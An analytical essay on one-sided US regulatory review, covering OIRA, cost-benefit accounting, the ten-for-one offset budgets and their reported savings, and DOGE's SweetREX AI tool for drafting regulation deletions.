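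OIRA also tends to examine deregulation less closely than regulation. Driesen recounts that in the early 1980s it argued with EPA at length over whether a possible tightening of the standard for airborne particles needed a cost-benefit analysis, but cleared the repeal of a hydrocarbon standard in two days without one. Clinton's order brought deregulation within the scope of review, but Bagley and Revesz doubt that this changed much in practice. When EPA relaxed the rules in 2002 on when old industrial plants must install modern pollution controls, OIRA asked for a fuller analysis but accepted EPA's answer that the data had gaps. It did not challenge EPA's claim that the change would make the air cleaner. EPA's inspector general later found that this claim lacked adequate scientific support.

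If an agency knows that OIRA may block a strict rule but will never object to a weak one, the safe course is to draft a weaker rule or work on another subject. Officials at the Department of Transportation told the GAO that they don't propose certain provisions because they know OIRA will reject them. These changes don't show up in the review, so a count of what OIRA altered understates its influence.

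### The defence of OIRA

Sunstein replies that critics misunderstand what OIRA does. He describes it as mostly a coordinator that circulates each draft to the departments with relevant expertise, so that the Department of Agriculture can say how an environmental rule would affect farmers and the Department of Energy can comment on power supplies. Costs and benefits matter, he says, especially for the biggest rules, but they are not usually the main issue. When a rule is late, it is usually because government specialists have raised a legal or technical problem that is still unresolved.

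Sunstein says this is an impressionistic account of his own three years, so it doesn't contradict what Driesen found for 2001 and 2002. But it does offer a different explanation for a tilt, which could come from the mix of people OIRA consults even if OIRA itself isn't hostile to regulation. The departments that comment on an EPA draft are often those closest to the industries that would pay for the rule. Sunstein's account doesn't answer the point about missing rules, because OIRA can't convene a meeting about a draft that doesn't exist.

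The other defence is that the tilt is necessary. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, both former heads of OIRA, wrote in 1986 that an agency "will invariably wish to spend 'too much' on its goals". On this view, an agency gets credit for pursuing its mission while somebody else pays, so it needs a check from an office with no programme to promote. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, called the problem tunnel vision. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, reports broad agreement in the literature that such safeguards are needed, except among professors of environmental law. The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of OIRA, mentions a further argument, that the easy gains from regulation may already have been made, so each new rule achieves less and costs more.

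Bagley and Revesz answer that the same theories of bureaucratic behaviour predict too little regulation at least as readily as too much. Organized interests can capture an agency, or bend it to their own ends, and a regulated industry is often better placed to do this than the public. Agencies also differ in their biases, so if EPA leans towards regulation, the Department of Energy may well lean against it. A check that pushes both in the same direction will make one agency's bias worse.

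As in the earlier model, a review that corrects only excessive strictness misses little if rules start out much too strict on average, so the defense of OIRA depends on that being true. But many supporters of cost-benefit analysis, including Sunstein, based their case on the observation that spending per life saved varies enormously from rule to rule. They concluded that some rules need tightening and others loosening. If they are right, a review that only loosens rules can't deliver the consistency they want. Shapiro's *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis* (2006) found little empirical evidence for either side's account of what cost-benefit analysis does to rulemaking.

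### Attempts to look the other way

John Graham, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, tried to correct the imbalance. In 2001 he began sending agencies "prompt letters" suggesting issues they should take up. In one, he asked the workplace safety agency to consider promoting defibrillators, and in another he encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats.

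The letters were few and had little effect. Bagley and Revesz count fourteen in four years, while the Center for Progressive Reform counts seven in eight. Even by the higher count, OIRA sent three or four a year, whereas its ordinary review significantly affected 25 rules in a single year. Most of the letters supported better information rather than stricter rules. The workplace safety agency responded to the one on defibrillators with an information campaign for employers.

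Driesen concludes that none of the letters on health, safety or the environment started a new regulation. Bagley and Revesz think this is too harsh, since moving a rule up an agency's priority list can matter, but they agree that few letters asked for stricter rules. Some letters favored less strict rules. In January 2003, Graham asked a group of independent agencies to consider 49 reform proposals, many of them from industry.

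Staffing was part of the problem. OIRA had 22 people to review roughly 600 rules a year, or about 27 each, and the executive order did not require anyone to look for gaps. When only one direction of search is required, a busy office will search in that direction.

OIRA also asked the public which rules to change, and the results suggest that the answers depended partly on how it asked. In 2001 it received 71 nominations, 44 of them from the Mercatus Center. In 2002 it explicitly invited proposals for new rules as well as for repeals and changes. It received about 300 recommendations, more than a quarter of which would have made regulation stricter. In 2004 OIRA went back to asking for reductions in regulatory burden and received 189 suggestions. Of these, 93 concerned EPA rules, and all but two of the 93 came from industry or its allies. Different groups may have responded each time, so the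 wording may not explain all of the difference.

Michael Livermore and Revesz proposed a more permanent channel in 2013. Anyone can petition an agency to issue a rule, but agencies often deny or neglect these petitions. In The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, they suggested that OIRA should review those petitions. They reasoned that an interest group can capture an agency to stop a rule as well as to obtain one, so a review meant to guard against capture has to cover both.

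Petitions would give OIRA a finite set of documents to review instead of an unlimited search for missing rules, and agencies would keep their discretion over priorities. But a hazard would get attention only if somebody had the knowledge and money to file a petition about it.

Revesz later ran the office he had criticized, serving as administrator of OIRA under President Biden. By October 2025, under President Trump, OIRA was encouraging agencies to come to it early with ideas for deregulation.

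### What the analysis counts

A review can also be one-sided because of what it measures. When an agency repeals a rule, the analysis counts the savings in compliance costs as the benefit of the repeal and the rule's lost benefits as its cost. Those lost benefits are easy to undercount because benefits are harder to price than costs. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) that only about half of major rules come with estimates of both benefits and costs.

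Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $160 million in harm, but the agency can price only $60 million of that harm. The rule has a net benefit of $60 million a year. If only the priced benefits are counted, it appears to lose $40 million, and repealing it appears to gain $40 million. An analyst who evaluates adoption and repeal the same way will make the same mistake in both cases, because each calculation omits the $100 million in benefits that the agency can't price.

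This limits what we can learn from a GAO review of 11 rules that EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under Executive Order 13771, the 2017 order with a two-for-one offset requirement. Seven of the 11 repealed, amended or delayed an earlier rule. GovForum's *Selected HHS Regulatory Analyses Met Several Best Practices* (2021) reports that, for most of the seven, the GAO found the agencies had put a dollar value on the same types of benefits and costs as in their analyses of the earlier rules. Where the values differed, it was partly because the agencies had updated their assumptions, such as wages or the number of businesses affected.

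That is evidence against the crudest form of the charge, that an agency counts a benefit when it adopts a rule and omits it when it repeals the rule. But both analyses could leave the same benefit without a dollar value and still count as consistent. The GAO also recommended that the HHS agency in charge of Medicare improve how it assesses important effects and analyses alternatives.

#### The 2023 revision of Circular A-4

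Opponents of strict regulation make the reverse complaint about *Circular A-4*, OMB's instructions to agencies on how to do cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration's November 2023 revision of the 2003 version lowered the rate at which analysts discount future benefits, had them examine how a rule's effects fall on different groups, and counted the worldwide effects of climate change among a rule's benefits. Shapiro, who is critical of Trump's policy, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that the changes generally gave regulation more support.

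The discount rate alone can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in thirty years is worth $131 million today at a rate of 7 per cent, and $552 million at 2 per cent. A rule that cost $300 million now would fail at the first rate and pass easily at the second. Because the costs of a rule often come early and its benefits late, a lower rate usually favours regulation. The choice of rate can also bias the analysis against regulation. In the 1980s OMB insisted on 10 per cent for environmental benefits, which would shrink the same $1 billion to $57 million.

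Counting climate damage outside the United States raises a different objection. If American firms and consumers bear the costs of a rule while much of the benefit goes to people abroad, counting both in full does not show whether the rule is good for Americans. Supporters can reply that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and that every country would do too little if each counted only its own share of the damage. Looking at how a rule affects different groups is less clearly one-sided, since poorer households can suffer from higher prices as well as from pollution.

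Several changes that all favour regulation can still be right, just as 24 weakenings out of 25 don't prove that OIRA was wrong. Whether the changes are right depends on whether the old figures were too low. OMB did at least open the draft to criticism, consulting nine outside reviewers and receiving nearly 4,500 public comments, of which 185 were both distinct and substantive. According to Robinson, many commenters praised the revision while objecting to particular provisions, and OMB had to settle the disagreements itself. If it settled them badly, every analysis in the government would have been affected, and repeating an analysis under the same circular would not have revealed the error.

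President Trump rescinded the revision in January 2025 through Executive Order 14192, restoring the 2003 version, which expressly covers repealing rules as well as adopting them. The order also requires agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one.

#### The October 2025 memo

Nine months later, OIRA made it easier to repeal rules. Its *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing deregulation that rests on a factual record, and 14 days for repealing rules that are unlawful on their face. OIRA may take longer over actions that are complex, deregulate whole sectors, or are likely to end up in court. The review period for new regulations remains 90 days. Jeffrey Clark, the acting administrator, complained that rulemaking had become slow enough to hold back the administration's agenda. Driesen had made much the same complaint about OIRA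 delaying stricter rules.

Clark also urged agencies to repeal unlawful rules without first asking for public comments. There is a fair case for this if a rule is in fact unlawful, because no amount of benefit can make it legal. But The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that agencies are to act when they are convinced that a rule is unlawful and their position has "a reasonably good chance of success on the merits". If that means a 60 per cent chance, then 40 in every 100 rules that only just qualify would be lawful. Public comment is one way to catch these false flags before the repeal takes effect.

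The last part of the memo concerns what counts as a benefit. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the memo presents deregulation as a good in itself, not merely the removal of a burden. Shapiro notes that agencies need not quantify some of these benefits, including "increases in the scope of private freedom".

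It is reasonable to count effects that nobody can price. Sunstein, for example, says that human dignity deserves weight in regulatory decisions. But the analysis is biased if it counts such effects on only one side. In 2002 OIRA opposed an EPA rule on polluted runoff from building sites, which would have cost $2.46 billion. EPA's consultant estimated the benefits it could price at $3.2 billion to $5 billion. Cleaner beaches, fewer infections and wildlife protection were additional, unpriced benefits, and Driesen found that OIRA apparently gave them little weight. An even-handed review would treat unpriced benefits the same way whether they came from adopting a regulation or repealing one.

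EPA moved further from that standard in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone but kept pricing the costs of compliance. It cited uncertainty in the benefit estimates. The uncertainty is real, and environmental lawyers such as Driesen have long argued that pricing health and life is unreliable. But EPA could have conveyed the uncertainty with a range of values, whereas leaving a benefit out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. EPA expected the diesel rule of 2004, for example, to prevent more than 12,000 early deaths. If it had priced only compliance, the analysis would have listed a cost of $2 billion a year alongside counts of avoided deaths and hospital visits, with no way to calculate a net benefit.

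OIRA's review is supposed to catch distortions of this kind in an agency's figures, so OIRA needs some independence from the agency. *White House wrote half of EPA's cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that OMB supplied 30 of the 63 pages of the draft analysis for EPA's 2025 proposal to stop regulating greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. Those pages included a new method for adding up costs and benefits. The report is based on emails and drafts, which leave it unclear who wrote the pages. OIRA and EPA had also worked together on the analysis of the diesel rule, but this time the White House bypassed the agency's career staff, so the economists most likely to notice a missing benefit had little part in the work.

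## Regulatory budgets and offset requirements

OIRA reviews rules one at a time, so it can approve a hundred in a year, each with benefits above its costs, without anyone deciding whether the total burden is acceptable. A regulatory budget caps the total costs that an agency's rules may impose in a given period. An offset requirement makes the agency remove existing rules or costs for each new rule. President Trump has imposed both in each of his terms. Executive Order 13771, in force from 2017 to 2021, required two removals for each new rule, and Executive Order 14192, issued in January 2025, requires ten.

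### How an agency pays for a new rule

*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) requires each agency to complete ten deregulatory actions for each regulatory one by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The savings must cover the cost of the agency's new rules. In fiscal 2025, agencies also had to finish the year with total costs "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, OMB sets each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can permit an increase or require a cut.

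Agencies can bank any surplus savings, which never expire. If an agency saves $200 million by removing rules and its new rule costs $150 million, it can put the remaining $50 million towards another rule in a later year.

In this account, an agency that repeals a rule may count as savings only what it would have treated as costs when adopting the rule, and it doesn't deduct the benefits the public loses. Clark gives the example of a safety rule that reduces medical bills. If the agency has always classed lower medical bills as a benefit, it must leave out the higher bills that follow repeal. Mancini (2017), in *Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13771*, gave agencies the same instruction for the earlier order.

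Here is how the account would treat three actions, with invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Action | Change in compliance costs | Change in benefits | Net effect on the public | Entry in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a good new rule | +100 | +500 | +400 | 100 charged |
| Repeal a bad old rule | −100 | −40 | +60 | 100 credited |
| Repeal a good old rule | −100 | −500 | −400 | 100 credited |

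Without savings to offset the new rule, the agency can't issue it, and the public forgoes a gain of 400. If the agency offsets the new rule by repealing the bad old one, the public gains 460. If it repeals the good old one instead, the public gains nothing overall, but the account is the same in both cases. The agency could also repeal the good old rule, adopt nothing, and bank a credit of 100, which would leave the public 400 worse off.

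Under the guidance, Executive Order 12866 still applies, so agencies must weigh benefits against costs before they adopt or repeal a rule. Mancini adds that the need for an offset can't be a reason for a repeal. An agency that followed these safeguards would keep the beneficial old rule. But an agency must find an offset for a new rule that passes the cost-benefit test, whereas it earns a credit for a repeal that passes. A harmful repeal can also pass the test if the agency can't put a dollar value on the lost benefits, as in the earlier example.

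### The case for a budget

DeMuth made the case for a regulatory budget in 1980, before he ran OIRA, and Jeffrey Rosen and Brian Callanan revived it in 2014. An agency has to stay within a budget when it spends public money, but there is no such limit on what it can order companies to spend, so it has little reason to choose between rules that look worthwhile. A cap on the spending its rules require would force it to choose between them.

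A cap can improve on case-by-case review if agencies overestimate benefits. Suppose an agency has four possible rules that cost 100 each, with estimated benefits of 500, 300, 150 and 110. All four pass a cost-benefit test. A cap of 200 on total costs would allow only the best two and appear to forgo a net gain of 60 from the others. But if true benefits are only two thirds of the estimates, the third rule breaks even and the fourth loses 27, so the public is better off without them. The optimizer's curse, described earlier, gives some reason to expect such overestimates.

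Budgets also give agencies a reason to revisit old rules. Reviewing a rule from 1975 takes staff time and may annoy companies that have already paid to comply, and the agency usually gains little from it. Under an offset requirement, cutting the old rule gives the agency room to issue a new one. This is perhaps the best argument for offsets, because a neglected old rule can do harm for decades.

One reason to leave benefits out of a regulatory budget is that if agencies could deduct them, they could escape the cap by estimating them generously. Spending budgets leave benefits out too, since a department can't exceed its budget by promising that the extra money will do a lot of good.

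That is a good argument for having a cap, but not for setting it at any particular level. A finance ministry that ordered every department to end ten programmes for each new one, and to spend less each year, would be assuming that spending was far too high. A regulatory budget that requires costs to fall rests on the same assumption about regulation. The requirement does little harm while agencies have plenty of bad rules to remove, but if it is renewed every year, they run out of bad rules and have to remove good ones. OMB could prevent this by granting allowances for higher costs, which both orders permit.

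### Two for one, 2017 to 2021

OIRA reported that agencies had easily beaten the two-for-one target. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) examined five agencies responsible for more than half of the deregulatory actions and found that the ratio depended on a mismatch. OIRA counted deregulatory actions of any size, but it counted new rules only if they were "significant", which broadly means that they cost a lot or raise important policy questions. GAO's figures show how much this matters:

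| What is counted | Deregulatory | Regulatory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agencies, OIRA's method | 286 | 32 | 9 to 1 |
| Five agencies, significant actions only | 60 | 32 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Whole government, OIRA's method | 538 | 97 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Whole government, significant actions only | 193 | 97 | 2 to 1 |

Even on the stricter count, the government as a whole roughly met its target. But some of the deregulatory actions it counted were withdrawals of proposals that had never taken effect. In 2018, for example, the Transportation Security Administration withdrew its 2008 proposal for a security programme for large private aircraft.

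GAO also examined nine deregulatory actions, most of them large. Officials said that eight would probably have gone ahead without the executive orders, and that many were under way before the orders existed. The sample is small, and the officials were describing a policy that the next president had revoked or was about to revoke. Still, the answer came from several agencies, and it suggests that the orders often gave agencies credit for work they would have done anyway.

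The order had a clearer effect on what agencies did not do. The Coast Guard told GAO that it had given lower priority to 13 projects that would otherwise have gone forward, including rules on commercial fishing vessels and offshore activities. We don't know whether those rules would have been worth their cost, and the savings reports couldn't show it because they had no entries for rules that agencies never wrote.

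The cap also did not prevent costly rules that the president wanted. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the period with $37 billion in added costs, largely from immigration rules, but still complied because OMB had granted it an allowance. Executive Order 14192 exempts immigration rules altogether, so similar costs would no longer be counted.

In *Deregulatory Deceptions*, Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro (2020) counted completed actions in the agencies' own twice-yearly agendas instead of OIRA's lists, leaving out withdrawals. They found about three new completed actions for each one labelled deregulatory. This doesn't mean that regulation grew three times as fast as it shrank, because an action without that label may add little burden. Their count of economically significant rules, those with the largest effects, is more informative. It showed one deregulatory action for each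 regulatory one, even on assumptions that favoured the administration.

Coglianese and colleagues also checked President Trump's claim to have removed nearly 25,000 pages of regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all the binding rules in force, had 185,053 pages in 2016 and 185,984 at the end of 2019. As they acknowledge, the administration issued fewer significant new rules than other recent administrations. It slowed the growth of regulation much more than it reduced existing regulation.

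### The 129 to 1 ratio

The reported ratio was much higher under the second order. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones for fiscal 2025, or 129 to 1, with savings of $211.8 billion.

OIRA counts new rules only if they are significant, but it counts removals of even minor ones. Its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives two reasons: significant rules impose most of the measurable costs, and counting small removals encourages agencies to make them. Both are reasonable when the account is in dollars, because leaving out a few low-cost rules hardly changes the total. They don't work for a ratio of removals to new rules, because a one-page notice then counts as much as a rule that costs billions.

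Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. Counting only those brings the ratio down to 43 to 1, a figure OIRA also publishes. The other 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers, according to *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center. Guidance can burden the businesses that follow it, so there is a case for counting it. But an agency can usually withdraw guidance without a public comment period, and new administrations routinely withdraw their predecessors' guidance whether or not they have a ratio to meet.

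Many of the 218 changes to the Code were housekeeping. The Department of Agriculture took credit for deleting tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier. Almost all of the Federal Communications Commission's actions were also housekeeping. The commission issued one new regulatory action and exactly ten deregulatory ones that year.

Under OIRA's definition, a deregulatory action must reduce costs. Yet its table includes 14 agencies that completed a total of 108 deregulatory actions and reported zero savings, to the nearest million dollars. The Department of Labor had 26 of these actions and the Department of the Interior had 22. The 108 actions make up about one in six of those in the headline ratio, though some may have produced savings that nobody could measure.

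### Where the $211.8 billion came from

Three departments accounted for most of the savings. The Treasury reported $128.6 billion, or 61 per cent of the total, followed by DHS with $47.7 billion and HHS, the health department, with $19.3 billion. The Department of Transportation completed 78 actions and saved $23 million, or about $300,000 per action.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the Treasury's total is implausible because none of its 118 actions was a rulemaking. The Treasury's list consists mainly of tax notices and old rulings that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declared obsolete because they "no longer provide useful information". One concerned a tax provision that Congress had permanently repealed in 2013, so taxpayers can't have been spending billions to comply with it.

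The criticism of the notices is fair, but the claim that there was no rulemaking appears to be wrong. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026), a newsletter from a centre-right think tank, credits $84 billion in savings to a 2025 rule from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The rule removed 99.8 per cent of the burden of a Biden-era requirement that companies report their real owners. If OIRA included it in the Treasury's total, as its date and size suggest, about two thirds of that total came from one substantial change to a rule still in effect.

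That makes the savings more believable, but it also raises the problem of forgone benefits again. The reporting requirement was meant to help investigators trace money hidden behind shell companies, and the $84 billion doesn't subtract the value of whatever help they lost.

The figures for DHS are harder to interpret. Congress let the legal authority for a chemical plant security programme expire in July 2023, and the department later rescinded the programme's standards, along with the website that plants used to comply with them. Clark tells agencies to count only the costs that a rule would have imposed after its repeal, so an expired programme should have added little. Much of DHS's total may have come from other actions. For example, American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) mentions that the administration put a value on letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at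 security, which did save people time. OIRA hasn't published worksheets for individual actions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

The total also depends on every saving being permanent. OIRA has a good reason to use a single time horizon, because without one an agency could offset a permanent rule that costs $200 million a year by delaying another rule of the same cost for just one year. At OIRA's discount rate of 7 per cent, the permanent rule has a present-value cost of $2.9 billion, while the delay saves only $200 million. But permanence is a strong assumption when presidents reverse each other's policies. The $211.8 billion is equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year forever. If a new administration restored all the old requirements after four years, the savings would be worth about $50 billion.

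The strongest evidence of a change in 2025 comes from outside the account. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. Outgoing administrations rush rules through in their last year, so first years are a fairer comparison. Biden issued 70 such rules in his first year and Obama 54, though Trump issued only 23 in the first year of his first term. As with the first order, the main result was fewer new rules, and a count doesn't show whether the rules that weren't issued would have been good or bad.

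### The $1.3 trillion repeal

By 2 July 2026, nine months into the next fiscal year, the American Action Forum had counted 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones, with net savings of $1.1 trillion. Its ratio of between six and seven to one is far below OIRA's, partly because it counts only published rules with a measurable economic effect. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, finds a ratio of only about two to one among economically significant rules.

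Nearly all of the $1.1 trillion came from one repeal. In February 2026, EPA ended its limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks, which had mainly worked by making vehicles burn less fuel. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces savings of over $1.3 trillion by 2055, about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from electric vehicle chargers that people won't need to buy. The fact sheet doesn't mention the extra fuel that drivers will have to buy.

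In one of EPA's main scenarios, which uses the government's central forecast of fuel prices, the extra fuel, maintenance and other costs come to almost $1.5 trillion. The repeal would leave Americans $180 billion worse off in that scenario, according to FactCheck.org's *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (2026). This is close to the third row of the table above. The budget's accounting rules treat fuel savings as a benefit, so EPA gets full credit for cheaper vehicles with no deduction for the higher cost of driving them.

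Most of EPA's other scenarios show a net saving, because they assume cheaper oil, count only the first two and a half years of fuel savings, or both. There is evidence that car buyers will pay extra for only about two and a half years of fuel savings. If buyers are being short-sighted, an analyst should still count the later savings. But they may also be accepting something they dislike about efficient cars, such as weaker performance, and that loss may cancel out the later savings. EPA assumed in half of its scenarios that it cancels them completely. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, and several colleagues told EPA that the research doesn't support this assumption. They also objected that EPA had already included the cost of maintaining performance, so it was counting the same loss twice.

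None of the scenarios includes the value of the standards' health and climate benefits, which EPA estimated in 2024 at $200 billion and $1.6 trillion, respectively. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, includes air quality and climate costs and concludes that repealing the car standards alone would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. EPA's main defence is that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to set these standards. If that is right, EPA could not have kept them, however large their benefits.

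American Action Forum estimates that EPA's repeal, the largest by any agency, contributed $1.09 trillion in savings to the regulatory budget, about 24 times the cost of all 11 new regulatory rules in its tally. Banked savings don't expire, so EPA could impose expensive rules for years without running out of credit, unless OMB sets EPA's allowance low enough to prevent it. The cap is meant to make agencies choose carefully among new rules, but it would then do little to restrain EPA.

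Regulatory budgets also leave out the costs of exempt rules, even though an exemption doesn't reduce the burden on the people who fill in the forms. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* describes an HHS rule that would create 18.6 million hours of paperwork and cost about $2.4 billion over five years. HHS treated it as exempt because OIRA allows exemptions for rules that save the federal government a substantial amount of money.

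### What other countries count

OIRA defends counting small removals by pointing to similar practices in Canada and the United Kingdom. But many foreign schemes differ from the American one in which costs they count. Mannix (2017), in *Shining a Light on Regulatory Costs*, notes that other countries have used some form of administrative burden, meaning the cost of dealing with forms, records and reports. Canada's one-for-one rule, which began in 2012, covers only these costs, and the European Union's one-in, one-out policy concentrates on them.

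This greatly affects which rules an offset can block. Suppose a rule requires a factory to install a $95 million filter and file reports that cost $5 million. Under the American order, the agency must find $100 million in savings before it can issue the rule. Under a scheme that counts only paperwork, it must find $5 million, which it might do by simplifying some other form. The public also tends to lose less from a simpler form than from a missing filter. But such a scheme doesn't require any offset for the $95 million, so it can't do what DeMuth wanted from a budget.

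Britain counted a wider range of business costs. Its one-in, one-out rule of 2011 became one-in, two-out and then one-in, three-out, and from 2015 the government also had to set itself a Business Impact Target for total savings. The target excluded taxes, rules that implemented European law and, later, the National Living Wage, a higher minimum wage that was among the most expensive obligations of the period. Business costs could therefore rise while the government reported progress. Britain also had an independent body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, to check departments' estimates. A similar committee could have asked DHS how much it had claimed for the expired chemical programme. Parliament abolished the target in 2023.

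### Effort moves to what is easy to count

The earlier model produced four kinds of error: blindness to the neglected direction, one-way drift, inflated totals and over-flagging. Offset requirements add a fifth by shifting effort to easily counted items. Suppose an agency needs ten removals before it can issue a new rule. Withdrawing an obsolete tax notice takes an employee a week and saves no one any money, while rewriting a rule still in force takes a year and saves businesses $20 million. Each counts as one removal, so a busy agency will withdraw ten notices in ten weeks of work rather than spend ten years of work to save businesses $200 million.

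This can happen even if the agency judges every item correctly. The notices it withdraws really are obsolete, but the harm comes from the rules still in force that nobody had time to examine. A two-sided review could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded staff for the number of changes they made, but one-sided programmes are especially exposed because counting removals is such an obvious way to measure their success.

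There are signs that this has happened. In the first programme, GAO could identify only about 10 per cent of the five agencies' deregulatory actions as guidance or other measures outside ordinary rulemaking. In fiscal 2025, when the target was five times as high, about two thirds of all actions did not change the Code of Federal Regulations. The two categories aren't identical, and the second figure covers only the first eight months of an administration, when withdrawing guidance is quickest. The higher target may therefore explain only part of the difference.

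OIRA anticipated some of this. Clark warns agencies not to split a deregulatory action to raise their count, or to bundle unrelated new rules to lower the number they must offset. The requirement to save money should also help, since repealing an obsolete notice saves nothing. But an agency can meet the ratio with minor cleanup and the savings target with one very large repeal, without touching the many mid-sized rules where careful review might do the most good.

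Those rules can be hard to change for political reasons too. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that established companies often like rules that keep out new competitors, and may quietly defend them while calling for general deregulation. But nobody lobbies to keep a tobacco rule whose programme ended twenty years ago. Software can now find such obsolete rules and draft their removal in bulk, and the promoters of SweetREX, the AI tool mentioned earlier, promise that it will help agencies meet the ten-for-one ratio.

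## An AI tool for eliminating federal regulations

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump created under Elon Musk, brought an AI tool called SweetREX to HUD, the US housing department. DOGE's slides for HUD staff called it an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who was an undergraduate at the time. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that Democracy Forward, a legal group that has sued the administration over its use of AI, obtained the slides and staff instructions under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

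beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reproduces part of a Washington Post report on a slide deck dated 1 July 2025. DOGE proposed to run the tool on roughly 200,000 federal regulations and estimated that about 100,000 could be eliminated. DOGE said the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation there, perhaps more than 1,000. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the White House said it had not approved any single plan.

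Under the deck's timetable, agencies would finish their own lists by 1 September, and DOGE would then combine them into "a delete list of 50% of all Federal Regulations". Setting the share in advance causes errors even if reviewers judge every regulation correctly. If only 40,000 of the 200,000 regulations should be eliminated, a list of 100,000 would have to include at least 60,000 that should be kept, so at most 40 per cent of the list could be right.

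### From statute to draft repeal

One example in the staff guide HUD released is section 1435.318, a farm regulation that sets penalties in the government's sugar programme. A processor that knowingly sells more sugar than its allocation must pay three times the market value of the sugar involved.

The software first looks up the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority and downloads their text from the official online US Code. This is sensible because the AI model doesn't have to recall the law from memory. But DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory text, not court decisions, compliance costs, accident records or the agency's original reasons for the rule.

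The model then tests the regulation against nine criteria, each of which is a ground for removing it. Seven closely follow the classes in Executive Order 14219, described earlier. The other two cover rules that merely restate a statute and rules that treat people differently by race. Three of the nine concern economic effects, such as costs to private parties that appear to outweigh public benefits. The model has to judge these as "high-level" policy questions, apparently without any figures. DOGE told staff that the results would include a basic economic impact and that a more complex analysis would follow in about a month.

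Several of the criteria have an obvious opposite that the model was not asked to look for:

| Ground for removal | Opposite fault, with no criterion |
|---|---|
| The rule goes beyond the best reading of the statute | The rule fails to do something the statute requires |
| Its costs appear to outweigh its benefits | A stricter version would add more benefit than cost |
| It only restates the statute | It leaves out detail that people need in order to comply |

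The tool then gives a yes-or-no verdict in a column headed "Statutorily Required". If the verdict is no, it proposes deleting the whole section. In one example, it found nothing in the statute "implicitly necessitating this general compliance statement". Congress often permits an agency to write a rule without requiring it to, so a strict test of what is required would mark many lawful and useful rules for deletion. The tool may not have been that strict, since the guide's example of a "yes" verdict cites a provision "authorizing" something.

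The sugar regulation appears in the part of the guide on sections that staff are keeping, but the example brackets two of its clauses as proposed deletions, including the penalty for processors. The guide doesn't give the reason. Staff could cut the penalty clause as redundant if the statute sets the same penalty, or for lacking a clear legal basis if it doesn't. A clause avoids both criteria only if it adds useful detail and stays within what the statute allows.

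An employee who wants to keep the penalty enters the clause in a column for reversals and explains why. Otherwise the software removes the clause and drafts a marked-up copy of the regulation and two versions of the repeal. One is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comments before anything changes. The other is a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that the agency expects to be uncontroversial. Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to OIRA. When the public comments arrive, the software groups them by argument, staff choose which arguments to use, and the software drafts the final rule within minutes.

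### How the form favours deletion

Deletion was "the default case", as mentioned earlier, and the spreadsheet gave HUD staff these choices for each section:

| Tool's verdict | Staff response | Explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree | None | Delete the section; staff review of its content ends |
| Not required | Disagree | Three or four sentences | Keep the section; look for clauses to delete |
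| Required | Agree | None | Keep the section; look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Disagree | One sentence | Delete the section; staff review of its content ends |

Programme staff finish reviewing a section once they decide to delete it, though lawyers still have to edit the draft repeal. If staff keep the section, the tool searches it again for something to remove. Suppose that at each stage the tool wrongly proposes a cut to 10 per cent of sound sections, and staff catch half of these mistakes. About 5 per cent of sound sections will be deleted at the first stage and about 5 per cent of the rest will lose a clause at the second, so nearly 10 per cent will be wrongly deleted or cut.

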